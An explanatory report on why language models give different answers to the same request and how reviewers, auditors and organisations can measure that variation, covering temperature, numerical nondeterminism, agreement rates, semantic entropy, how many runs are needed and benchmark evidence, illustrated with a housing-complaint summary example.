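# Making uncertainty in generative AI outputs visible to reviewers, auditors and organisations

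## Why the same request gets different answers, and who needs to know

Generative AI systems produce text, images or code on request. Those that write text run on large language models, programs that have learned statistical patterns from enormous collections of writing, and they may answer the same request differently each time. Most products show one answer and give no sign that there could have been another. Suppose a caseworker at a housing office asks a language model to summarise a tenant's long complaint about a leak, and sends the request five times, each time in a fresh session. In four summaries, the tenant wrote to the landlord on 3 March and the landlord sent nobody for seventeen days. In the fifth, the tenant waited seventeen days before telling the landlord. A caseworker who asked only once might have received the fifth summary, which is as fluent as the others, and blamed the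 wrong party.

Each execution of the request is a run. Run-to-run variation is any difference between the outputs of runs that use the same request and visible settings.

### How a model chooses the next word

A language model writes one token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) illustrates this with a toy customer-support system that has read "refund order please" and has four candidates for what comes next. The model first computes a raw score for each: 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for escalating the case, 1.0 for asking a clarifying question and −1.0 for denying the request. The software then turns the scores into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each score, which makes every number positive, and dividing each result by the total. The probability of looking up the order is 12.18 divided by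 19.13, or 0.637.

The software then chooses among the four options by drawing a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1. Each option covers a stretch of that range equal to its probability, so looking up the order covers 0 to 0.637 and escalation covers 0.637 to 0.839. The software therefore looks up the order if it draws 0.5 but escalates the case if it draws 0.7, even though the customer and the message are the same.

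Temperature is a setting that controls how much chance enters this choice. The software divides every score by the temperature T before it computes the probabilities, so that candidate i, with score z_i, has the probability

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

A low temperature widens the gaps between the candidates and a high one narrows them, as Hydari and Iqbal's figures show:

| Candidate | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1.0 | Temperature 2.0 |
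|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate the case | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask a question | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny the request | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

The system denies the request about once in a thousand runs at a temperature of 0.5, and about once in thirteen at 2.0. A real model makes the same calculation over tens or hundreds of thousands of possible tokens.

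The software adds the chosen token to the text so far, and the model computes fresh scores from the longer text, so an early difference spreads to what comes later. Suppose four of the housing office's runs begin a sentence with "The landlord" and the fifth begins it with "The tenant". The words "waited seventeen days" fit well after either, and later sentences then follow from whichever came first. Longer answers have more points at which runs can diverge. If the leading candidate had a 99 per cent probability at every step, a text of 200 tokens would follow the leading candidates all the way through only about 13 per cent of the time. These differences matter more when the model acts as an agent, that is, when software carries out what it writes. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a database query that selects records marked "active" in one run and those marked "active" or "pending" in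 another, a difference of a few tokens that changes which records are returned.

### Why temperature zero does not remove the variation

Setting the temperature to zero seems to solve the problem because it removes the random draw. The formula would then divide by zero, so the software instead takes the highest-scoring token every time, a method called greedy decoding.

Some recent models do not let users set the temperature. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user posted an error message showing that the model had rejected a temperature of 0.1 and accepted only the default of 1. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, warns in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* that Claude 5 Sonnet ignores the setting. This is worse for record-keeping than an error message, because a log may show "temperature 0" for a run in which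 the setting had no effect.

In *Randomness In Large Language Models*, Coqueret, Llull and colleagues (2026) name four causes of varying answers: deliberate sampling, silent model updates, numerical rounding and expert routing. Setting the temperature to zero, where that works, removes only the sampling. Coqueret and colleagues conclude that researchers generally cannot reproduce a result exactly through a company's own interface. Running a model on one's own machines gives more control, but the result still depends on the complete set of hardware and software.

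Rounding matters because computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010. A language model performs vast numbers of such sums for each token. The errors are tiny and usually harmless, but when two candidates are almost tied they can change which one is chosen. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports one such case under greedy decoding. In one answer the leading candidates were "know" at 49.75 per cent and "have" at 43.91 per cent. In the other, "have" was at 46.65 per cent and "know" at 46.64, and the two answers differed from that word on. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the probabilities directly and found that the effect was negligible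 for those close to 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8.

Yuan and colleagues ran four models on twelve combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size (the number of requests processed together). On AIME'24, a mathematics competition test, one small reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the twelve combinations. That test has only 30 problems, so one problem moves the score by more than three points. On the larger MATH500, the same model's standard deviation was about 1 point. Calculating with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers brought both standard deviations close to zero.

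Engineers disagree about what changes the order of the sums from one run to the next. Yuan and colleagues point to the parallel threads inside a graphics processor, which may finish in a different order each time. Horace He quotes and disputes their explanation in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical article published by Thinking Machines in September 2025. He shows that repeating the same multiplication a thousand times on the same processor gives exactly the same result each time, and he attributes the variation to batch size instead. Providers process many users' requests together, and the size of the group affects how the software splits up its sums, so one user's answer can depend on how busy the service is. Yuan and colleagues varied the batch size and the hardware in their experiments, so their results also fit Horace He's explanation.

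His test of it is persuasive. Thinking Machines sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a large Qwen model at temperature zero and received 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". After the company rewrote the operations so that batch size no longer affected the order of the sums, all 1,000 texts were identical. The fix makes the model slower. In a separate trial, work that took 26 seconds in the ordinary configuration took 42 seconds in the faster of two repeatable ones.

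Mixture-of-experts models use expert routing, which sends each token to a few specialised sub-networks. Hydari and Iqbal stress that this step need not involve randomness. In a busy service, however, it can interact with the make-up of the batch and with how the system spreads its load.

Other changes come from the provider or from the outside world. *GUEST*, a set of guidelines for literature reviews that use generative AI (Kitchenham, Pizard and colleagues, 2026), separates major releases, which carry version numbers, from smaller changes to the safety filters, hidden instructions and PDF-reading software around the model. The smaller changes can happen daily or even hourly without public notice. And if a system searches the web or an archive before it answers, a page may have changed since the last run, so the model receives different text even when the user types the same words.

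Together these causes can have a large effect. *Same Prompt, Different Answer* reports 4,104 experiments on eight models and five providers, at temperature zero and with a fixed seed (the starting number for the random draws). Models on providers' servers reproduced their own outputs 22.1 per cent of the time, against 95.6 per cent for models on local machines. *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models* uses the term "background temperature" for the remaining randomness, since a service set to zero behaves as if it had a small effective temperature of its own.

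### Wording, detail and conclusion

A failure to reproduce an output may be trivial. *LLM Stability* (2024) found that models rarely gave identical raw text across five runs. The answers extracted from that text were much more stable, though rarely 100 per cent stable.

In the housing case, "sent nobody for seventeen days" and "took seventeen days to respond" differ in wording. A summary that mentions the ruined carpet and one that leaves it out differ in supporting detail, as do the two versions of Feynman's birthplace, both of which are true. The fifth summary differs in its conclusion, because it changes who was at fault. Whether a difference is one of detail or conclusion depends on how the summary will be used. If the office pays compensation for damaged belongings, the omission of the carpet decides the claim, and that detail becomes part of the conclusion. Hydari and Iqbal make a similar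 distinction between differences of surface form and differences that alter an action, a cost or a risk. Software cannot make this distinction without knowing the purpose of the output, and Kitchenham and colleagues leave the user responsible for telling harmless variations in language from invalid responses.

### What changed between the runs

Sending the same request five times in one afternoon shows only how much the answers vary when it is repeated. Rewording the request usually produces more variation. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compared the two under the same sampling settings. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, answers to different wordings disagreed in correctness more often than repeated answers to one wording. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, answers disagreed in 6.6 per cent of repeats and 17.2 per cent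 of rewordings. The exception was a model that got only about 1 per cent of its questions right, so correctness could vary little. A caseworker who repeats a request word for word may therefore see five matching summaries without learning what a colleague's wording would have produced.

The choice of model also affects the output. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) measured the sources of variation in creative writing tasks. The prompt accounted for 36 per cent of the variation in originality, the choice of model for 41 per cent and repetition for 11 per cent. For the quantity of output, the shares were 4, 51 and 34 per cent. These shares will not carry over to complaint summaries, but they show how much the result depends on what one measures. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*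 (2026) explains that averaging over repeats and rewordings reduces the noise from both, but the effect of having picked one model or one temperature remains until somebody tries others.

Change over time is the easiest to misread. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing the brands that models recommend, warns that drift in a model or service looks like noise in data from a single period, so auditors have to test for it. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) questions the assumption, made by researchers who pool repeated runs, that all the runs come from one stable distribution. If performance shifts with the hour or the day, the pooled average does not describe performance at any particular time. If the housing office gets four matching summaries in March and a different one in June, it cannot tell whether the difference is due to chance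 or an update unless it repeats the request several times in each month.

### Consistent answers and correct answers

Consistency is the degree to which repeated runs agree. Correctness is agreement with the facts, or with a reference accepted in the field. Uncertainty is the doubt a well-informed reader should have about an output, and it may remain high even when every run agrees. A model's probabilities measure how likely each token is to come next, given the text so far and the patterns learned in training. If a model gives a false statement a probability near 1, it will produce that statement in nearly every run.

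All five summaries correctly date the complaint to 3 March, the date on the tenant's email. But an answer can also be consistent and wrong, which makes it a stable error. *When Stability Fails* (2026) tested three language models on selecting genes that met a statistical threshold, and compared their selections with those of DESeq2, a standard program for analysing gene activity. Repeated runs typically gave identical selections, but some of these had no gene in common with DESeq2's, because the model had returned either an empty list or the wrong genes. DESeq2 is a statistical method and can err, but that hardly explains why a model told to apply a stated threshold would miss every gene DESeq2 selected.

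Inconsistent runs can also include right answers, such as the four accurate summaries. A prompt with high average accuracy can still give inconsistent answers. *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026) tested many prompts on medical records with Llama 3 70B and rephrased each one three ways. Some of the most accurate prompts often gave a different answer when reworded, while some less accurate ones stayed consistent. Lastly, runs can be inconsistent and all wrong, as they would be if five summaries gave five different figures for the repair bill and none matched the invoice.

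Contradiction between runs is therefore a stronger signal than agreement. When a question has one right answer and two runs contradict each other, a reviewer can tell that at least one is wrong without looking up the answer. Agreement doesn't prove that either run is right. Contradiction is harder to interpret when the question calls for judgement. If the runs disagree about whether seventeen days was an unreasonable delay, competent caseworkers might disagree too.

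### Who needs to see the variation

A reviewer, the person who checks a particular output before it is used, has one summary and perhaps a few minutes. They need to know whether other runs reached a different conclusion, where in the text the runs diverged, and which passage of the complaint would settle the difference. Showing them eighty versions that differ in phrasing would make this information harder to find.

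An auditor examines how a system or organisation works rather than approving single outputs, and so needs evidence from many cases and a way to trace where a difference began. For agents, Hydari and Iqbal recommend logging the whole path: the text the model received, its output, each action and result, and every retry and safety check. The final answer often does not show where two runs diverged. They also suggest using seeded or greedy runs for diagnosis, with web pages and databases frozen, but warn that a repeatable test does not show that the live system will behave the same way each time.

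The organisation has to decide where to use the system and with which controls, such as human review, a second source or a narrower task. To do so, it needs to know how often conclusions change in each kind of work and what the consequences are when they do. A housing office might tolerate frequent differences in the summaries it uses to sort its post, but very few in those it uses to assign fault.

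The tenant also has an interest in knowing that the summaries vary. Contesting an output means challenging it with reasons and having somebody reconsider it. The tenant must first learn that a summary exists and that a language model wrote it, and must be able to read it beside the original complaint. Somebody with the authority to change the decision must then weigh the objection and reply. Proof that four other runs gave the opposite result is a good reason to reopen the case, but the evidence of who was at fault is the email of 3 March, not the four-to-one split. Running the request a sixth time does not count as reconsidering the output, since an office could keep asking until it got the summary it preferred.

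## Statistics of repeated answers: measures and number of runs

The housing office's four-to-one split is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose each answer were equally likely to blame the landlord or the tenant. Five runs would still split four to one or be unanimous 37.5 per cent of the time, the same as the chance of at least four heads or at least four tails in five coin tosses. To judge a set of runs, the office needs to measure how far they agree and estimate how much of that agreement could be luck.

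### Measures of agreement

Suppose the office asks the model ten times who caused the delay. Seven answers name the landlord, two the tenant and one a contractor. The wording differs from run to run, but the answers fall into three meaning clusters, which are groups of outputs with the same meaning.

The agreement rate is the share of runs that give the most common answer, here 7/10 or 0.7. It is easy to explain and suits short answers such as a category, a date or a yes or no. It doesn't show how the other runs are spread, so a 7–3 split and a 7–1–1–1 split both score 0.7. It also overstates agreement when there are few runs. The evenly divided model would have an average agreement rate of 0.69 over five runs, because one answer always appears at least three times.

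Pairwise agreement is the share of all pairs of runs that agree. If cluster c contains n_c of the n runs, it is

Σ_c n_c(n_c − 1) / n(n − 1).

Ten runs make 45 pairs. The cluster of seven contains 21 agreeing pairs, the cluster of two contains one and the single answer none, so pairwise agreement is 22/45, or 0.49. This estimates the chance that two caseworkers who each ask once will get the same answer. The measure also allows partial credit, so two lists of repairs can be scored by the share of items they have in common. But it does not show whether one answer dominates, because a 6–4 split and a 7–1–1–1 split both give 21/45.

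Semantic entropy measures how widely the outputs are spread over the meaning clusters. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, define it as

SE = −Σ_c p_c log p_c,

where p_c is the probability that an output falls in cluster c. Their main version estimates p_c from the probabilities that the model gave to the texts in the cluster. Many commercial services do not disclose those, so there is also a discrete version that uses the share of runs in each cluster, and it performed about as well. In the example it gives

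−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.250 + 0.322 + 0.230 = 0.80 nats.

A nat is the unit of entropy when it is calculated with natural logarithms; with base 2, the same figure is 1.16 bits. The entropy is zero when every output means the same and ln k when k clusters are equally common. Raising e to the entropy makes it easier to interpret. Here e^0.80 is 2.2, so the ten answers are about as spread out as 2.2 equally common ones. Semantic entropy suits free text, where nobody can list the possible answers in advance. Like pairwise agreement, it does not show which answer is most common. It also gives every difference in meaning the same weight, whether the outlier differs by putting the tenant at fault or by having the wrong street name.

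Software forms the clusters by testing for entailment, which means checking whether one text implies another. It compares each output in turn with a member of every existing cluster. If the two texts imply each other, the output joins that cluster; if it matches none, it starts a new one. "The landlord took seventeen days to reply" implies "the landlord took more than two weeks to reply", but the second does not imply the first, so they are separate answers. The test also takes the question into account, because an answer such as "the landlord" implies nothing without it.

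These measures don't work well on a whole summary. A page of text may contain twenty claims, and ten summaries that agree on nineteen of them could still form ten clusters, with the highest entropy that ten runs can produce (ln 10, or 2.30). For long texts it makes more sense to split one summary into its separate claims and count how many of the other runs support, contradict or omit each one. In the housing office example, all four other summaries support the fifth summary's claim that the tenant wrote on 3 March, but none supports its claim that the tenant waited seventeen days. Omissions need their own column, because a summary that leaves out the ruined carpet does not deny that the carpet was ruined.

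Farquhar and colleagues automated a version of this for biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 people. They extracted 150 factual claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and they computed the entropy of the new answers together with the original claim. Regenerating each sentence would not have worked, because the new sentence often turned to another subject, such as the person's profession instead of their family. Any claim-by-claim method takes claims out of their setting, so it can miss a summary that misleads through its order or omissions even though every sentence in it is fully supported.

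### When the clustering goes wrong

Pairwise agreement and semantic entropy both depend on a person or program sorting the outputs correctly, as does the agreement rate when the answers are free text. The table shows how a single sorting mistake affects the results for the ten answers about the delay.

| Clusters | What happened | Agreement rate | Pairwise agreement | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
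| 7, 2, 1 | Correct sorting | 0.70 | 22/45 (0.49) | 0.80 |
| 7, 3 | Tenant and contractor merged | 0.70 | 24/45 (0.53) | 0.61 |
| 8, 2 | Landlord and contractor merged | 0.80 | 29/45 (0.64) | 0.50 |
| 9, 1 | Landlord and tenant merged | 0.90 | 36/45 (0.80) | 0.33 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | Landlord answers split by wording | 0.40 | 10/45 (0.22) | 1.28 |

A false merger, which counts answers with different meanings as the same, always raises pairwise agreement and lowers the entropy. It is more dangerous than a false split, which only leads someone to check a disagreement that doesn't exist. With a false merger, the office sees nine answers out of ten in agreement when two of the nine blame the other party.

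*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) reports both errors in tests of common comparison tools on sets of 1,000 pairs of answers. Entailment models gave pairs such as "It is Paris" and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris" an average similarity of only 0.29 on a scale where 1 means identical, which leads to false splits. Sentence encoders, which turn a text into a list of numbers that reflects its topic, made the opposite error, giving an average of 0.91 to pairs that were alike except for a contradiction in the key fact. This weakness is especially serious for a complaint summary, because the correct and incorrect versions share almost all their words.

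Audits of entailment clustering on short answers are more reassuring. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports 94 per cent accuracy, and most errors came from separating different ways of saying "I don't know". Chejarla (2026), in *Anchor and Check*, checked only pairs that the software had merged, and found that 8 per cent of the 200 were clearly wrong. So a low overall error rate does not mean that false mergers are rare. For computer code, *Functional Entropy* (2026) reports that entailment models could not form meaningful clusters, so scores hardly varied between correct and incorrect programs. Grouping the programs by whether they did the same thing gave a much wider spread of scores.

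Whether two answers belong in the same group sometimes depends on the purpose of the question. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a question about when a television service was launched. Some answers were "1 October 1998" and others were "1998", and the software counted them as different. They are the same answer for a general reader but not for a caseworker checking a deadline.

Vague answers also make the result depend on the order of the runs. Chejarla describes a rule under which a date with a missing part matches any date that fits it, so "March" matches both "3 March" and "20 March", which do not match each other. All three land in one cluster if "March" comes first, but "20 March" starts a second cluster if "3 March" comes first. *HEDGE* (2025), a method for questions about images, puts all answers connected by a chain of links into one cluster, so one false link between a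 landlord answer and a tenant answer is enough to turn 7–2–1 into 9–1. For a single complaint, the simplest safeguard is to read the ten answers and sort them by hand.

### How many runs it takes to see a deviation

Suppose that a fraction p of all runs would give a deviating answer, and that each run is a separate draw. The chance that one run does not deviate is 1 − p, and the chance that none of n runs does is (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing at least one deviation is therefore

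1 − (1 − p)^n.

If one run in ten deviates, the chance of seeing at least one deviating run is 41 per cent with five runs and 65 per cent with ten. Reaching 95 per cent takes 29 runs, or 299 if only one run in a hundred deviates.

The same formula also gives an upper bound on the deviation rate when n runs show no deviation. At the 95 per cent level, the bound is the rate p at which n runs would have only a 5 per cent chance of showing no deviation: (1 − p)^n = 0.05, or p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For larger n, the bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

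| Runs | Chance of seeing a 1-in-10 deviation | Chance of seeing a 1-in-100 deviation | Upper bound if no run deviates | 3/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 5% | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 26% | 30% |
| 29 | 95% | 25% | 9.8% | 10.3% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 63% | 3.0% | 3.0% |

So five matching summaries are compatible with a model that gives a different account in up to 45 per cent of runs. All these figures hold only if the runs are independent. If the service returns stored copies of an earlier answer, a hundred matching texts count as one run.

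Unseen answers also distort the entropy estimate. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, compared the discrete version with a reference value from 100 runs and found that it was too low at the usual sample sizes. Ten runs can give at most 2.30 nats, even if the model has twenty equally likely answers and the true entropy is 3.00 nats.

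Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate the number of species in a forest from a small sample, and McCabe and colleagues use their method. The number of answers that have appeared exactly once, divided by the number of runs, estimates the probability that the next run will produce a new answer. In the 7–2–1 example, only the contractor has appeared once, so the estimate is 1/10. The Chao–Shen estimator, a standard correction from ecology, shrinks the three shares to 0.63, 0.18 and 0.09, then gives more weight to clusters that a sample of ten could easily have missed. This raises the entropy from 0.80 to about 1.00. McCabe and colleagues' own variant was usually even closer to the reference value. In *SENECA*, McCabe and Huang (2026) offer a newer correction, which had the lowest average error in simulations with ten samples and more than ten possible answers. They also point out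 that no entropy estimator is unbiased in general.

Chao and Shen's correction has no effect when all ten runs agree. Because no answer has appeared exactly once, the estimated chance of a new answer is zero and the entropy stays at zero. The 26 per cent bound in the table more accurately reflects what ten unanimous runs have established.

### Fixed counts or a stopping rule

Researchers often settle on five or ten repetitions out of habit or because of cost. In *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a survey of research on which sources AI search tools cite, Martinez (2026) discusses a proposal by Schulte and colleagues for seven to eight repetitions per prompt. Martinez accepts that number only as a starting point, since it came from a small set of Swiss queries with at most ten repetitions each. He considers it better to repeat until the interval around the estimate is narrow enough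 for the decision.

The decision may need only a rough estimate of how often runs depart from the main answer. If three of ten runs do so, an exact 95 per cent interval for the true rate extends from 7 to 65 per cent, which is nearly useless as a measurement. But if the office sends every complaint with a rate above 5 per cent to a senior caseworker, these ten runs are enough, because the whole interval lies above 5 per cent. Estimating the rate to within ten percentage points either way would take about 80 runs.

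*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a program from the UK AI Security Institute that applies such a rule to tests of language models. It stops when the credible interval is narrower than a width the user sets. This interval is the range that contains the true value with a stated probability, given the data and the starting assumptions. In nine trials with about 200 test items and ten planned repetitions of each, stopping at a width of five percentage points would have saved between 57 and 97 per cent of the runs. The average score moved by only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores near the top or bottom of the scale settled fastest.

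These savings apply to an average over 200 items. Estimating the deviation rate of a single complaint with an interval of the same width would take about 1,600 runs if that rate were 30 per cent. A rule of this kind can also end testing before a rare event has occurred. For success rates below 1 per cent, Pilditch's program therefore multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the limit, which prolongs testing. None of the nine trials had a rate low enough to trigger this safeguard, which he tested separately.

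Deciding when to stop based on the answers so far can mislead an office, much as it can when the office keeps asking until it gets the summary it prefers. With the evenly divided model, one answer will lead by three or more after exactly ten runs 34 per cent of the time. If the office checks after every run and stops as soon as one answer leads by three, it will find such a lead within ten runs 68 per cent of the time, which doubles the chance of a false impression that the model favours one answer.

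Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *CITE*, give a rule whose error guarantee holds no matter when sampling stops. The user names a target answer before the runs begin. The rule starts a score at 1 and multiplies it by 1 + λ each time the target comes up and by 1 − λ each time its closest rival does, where λ is a number between 0 and 1. The score must reach 60 to certify the target as the model's most common answer with at most a 5 per cent chance of error. Seven landlord answers and two tenant answers give a score of 4.4 with the best possible λ, which nobody would know in advance. If the proportions held, 30 runs would give about 82. By this standard, then, ten runs at 7–2–1 do not even establish that "the landlord" is the model's most common answer.

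The rule's second condition guards against answers that have not yet appeared. An answer with probability u stays unseen after t runs with probability (1 − u)^t, the same expression as before. Ota and colleagues need a bound that covers all possible answers and all stopping times at once, so theirs is looser. After ten runs, an unseen answer could have a probability of up to 40 per cent. *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers* (2026) instead uses prior knowledge of how a model's answers tend to be distributed. The simplest version of its method tracks only three counts, for the most common answer, the second most common and all others combined.

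### One case many times, or many cases a few times

With 500 runs, the office could send one complaint 500 times or 100 complaints five times each. If it sent only one, it would measure the variation in answers to that complaint precisely but learn nothing about the others. Sending 100 would give a reasonable estimate of the variation across the office's work as a whole, though a poor one for any single complaint.

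The same average error rate can come from different patterns of error. Suppose the summaries of 100 complaints blame the wrong party in 10 per cent of all outputs. Every complaint could go wrong one time in ten, or 80 complaints could never go wrong while the other 20 go wrong half the time. With five runs per complaint, about 41 complaints would show a disagreement under the first pattern and about 19 under the second. The office would want to review everything in the first case, and to find the 20 ambiguous or difficult complaints in the second.

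The second pattern also provides less information, because five runs on a complaint whose output never varies amount to one observation. By the usual formula for clustered samples, the 500 outputs then estimate the overall error rate only as precisely as 180 outputs from separate complaints would. Martinez therefore warns that treating all outputs as independent understates the uncertainty. Pilditch's program avoids this mistake by modelling runs as nested within test items.

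*The Dice Roll Method* makes the number of runs depend on which differences the auditor wants to detect. Its first version recommended fixed tiers: 5 to 7 runs for exploratory work, 10 to 12 for confirmation and 15 to 20 for rigorous audits. The corrected version withdraws them, because the reliability figures behind them came from synthetic data. In their place it proposes a pilot of about ten runs per question. From the pilot the auditor estimates how much the averages differ between questions (σ²_between) and how much the answers vary within one question (σ²_within). The reliability of an average over n runs is

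G = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within / n).

Setting the reliability G to 0.80 and solving for n gives n = 4 × σ²_within / σ²_between. If G is 0.90, the factor of 4 becomes 9.

The number of runs needed varies widely. For 250 distinct questions about brands, the variance was 0.414 between questions and 0.080 within them, so one run was enough to tell the questions apart. For five versions of a single question about gifts, the variance between versions was only 0.006. The formula then gave 56 runs, with a lower bound of 19 and no upper bound, so those data cannot establish how many runs are needed. With five runs for each of two conditions, such as two wordings of a prompt, a standard test would detect even a large difference only 15 to 19 per cent of the time. Reaching 80 per cent takes 15 to 25 runs of each. With three runs of each, the test can never reach the 5 per cent significance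 level, because six results can be divided between the conditions in only 20 ways and the two most extreme make up 10 per cent of those.

The brand data come from the protocol's own research group, which has ties to a company that sells the method. But the formula is standard in educational testing, and it also predicted reliability well in 37 of 39 comparisons on three datasets that other teams had collected. Those datasets did not involve complaint summaries, so an office would need its own pilot.

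### Why matching runs do not corroborate each other

Two runs can be independent draws from a model without being independent evidence about the complaint. If five caseworkers each independently misread one letter in five, all five would misread the same letter about three times in 10,000. But five runs of one model share the same training and request, so whatever causes an error in one run is likely to cause it in the others.

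Chejarla tested eight models on six sets of questions. When a model's first answer was wrong, a second run at a temperature of 0.8 repeated the same wrong answer 41 to 77 per cent of the time, depending on the question set. The same model given a different prompt repeated it 27 to 55 per cent of the time, and a model from another developer did so 19 to 44 per cent of the time.

His figures for MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, show that a matching second run adds little evidence that an answer is right. On average, the first answer was right for 805 questions in 1,000. A second run repeated 95 per cent of the right answers and 72 per cent of the wrong ones, so it would confirm about 765 right answers and 140 wrong ones. That makes 84.5 per cent of confirmed answers right, compared with 80.5 per cent of all first answers. A model from another family gave the same answer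 for 90 per cent of the right answers but only 44 per cent of the wrong ones, which raises the share of confirmed answers that are right to 89.4 per cent. These results are approximate because they are calculated from averages over eight models. The second model still repeated nearly half of the errors, so its agreement is not independent evidence that an answer is right.

The 3/n bound is an upper limit on how often the model would give a different answer, and it is just as tight when the model consistently repeats an error. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to catch arbitrary errors, which another run might have avoided, and they state that it does not help when a model has learned the error from its training data. Benchmark tests are needed to estimate what share of real errors each kind makes up.

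### Variation that comes from the request

Sometimes the answers vary because the question has two meanings. Suppose the office asks, "How long did the tenant wait?" The tenant waited 17 days for a reply and 40 days for the repair. If ten runs split evenly between the two figures, the agreement rate is 0.5, pairwise agreement is 20/45 and entropy is 0.69. The system looks unreliable on all three measures, although each answer is correct for one reading of the question.

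Semantic entropy alone does not separate ambiguity in a question from a model's lack of knowledge, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) computes the entropy separately for each clarified version of a question and again for all the answers pooled. The software sorts the pooled answers into clusters once and uses the same clusters throughout, so the figures are comparable. The pooled entropy minus the average of the separate ones is the part that comes from the ambiguity. If the two clarified questions about the tenant's wait get different answers, but each gets the same answer every time, the separate entropies are zero and the whole 0.69 comes from the wording. If the answers to each clarified question also split nine to one, with no overlap between the two sets, the pooled entropy is 1.02, of which 0.69 comes from the wording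 and 0.33 from the model.

In the first case, the question needs rewording, and stricter control on the model would not help. The method requires someone to list the possible readings, and variation caused by any reading they miss will be attributed to the model. The method can also miss ambiguity. If the model takes "wait" to mean the wait for a reply in all ten runs, the entropy is zero, and a caseworker who meant the wait for a repair will record 17 days instead of 40.

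## Benchmark tests of whether disagreement predicts error

A benchmark is a set of test questions with known answers. To find out whether disagreement predicts error, researchers ask a model each question several times and measure how much its answers disagree, using a measure such as the agreement rate or semantic entropy. They then check whether the wrong answers came with more disagreement than the right ones.

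Most studies report the result as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Suppose the housing office takes five old complaints whose cause it has already established, and asks the model about each one ten times. The most common answer is right for three complaints, with agreement rates of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.6, and wrong for two, with rates of 0.8 and 0.4. The right answer has the higher rate in five of the six possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

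An AUROC of 1 means the scores separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. Below 0.5, the wrong answers tend to have the better scores. Because only the order of the scores matters, researchers can compare signals that use different scales. But the office cannot tell from the AUROC how many errors remain among the answers with high agreement.

### How repetition became a test for errors

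Researchers first used repeated sampling to get better answers. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), models reasoned through each problem several times and the most common final answer was taken. This raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, by up to 17.9 percentage points over a single greedy answer. Other researchers then used the share of samples that gave the most common answer as a sign of how far to trust it.

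*SelfCheckGPT* (2023) extended the idea to free text. It assumed that invented facts would change from sample to sample, so it compared each sentence of articles written by GPT-3 with further samples on the same subject. The scores of its best variant correlated at 0.78 with human ratings of whole articles, against 0.58 for the best score based on GPT-3's own word probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues then tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of task and model. Its average AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.69 for an entropy that treated every difference in wording as a different answer.

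*The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (2025) found support for the assumption that disagreement predicts error on other kinds of task, using eight datasets that covered question answering, summarisation and database queries.

### Newer models

Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before they answer. Running them repeatedly might therefore be less useful, because a single run may already have tried and discarded several solutions. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) tested three mid-sized open models on 17 tasks in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*. They also asked the models to state their confidence as a number, and averaged it over the runs that gave the majority answer. The table shows the AUROC of each signal; law is one of the humanities tasks.

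| Signal | Runs | Mathematics | Science | Humanities | Law only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 | 0.574 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 | 0.594 |
| Agreement | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 | 0.614 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 | 0.668 |
| Both combined | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 | 0.654 |
| Both combined | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 | 0.681 |

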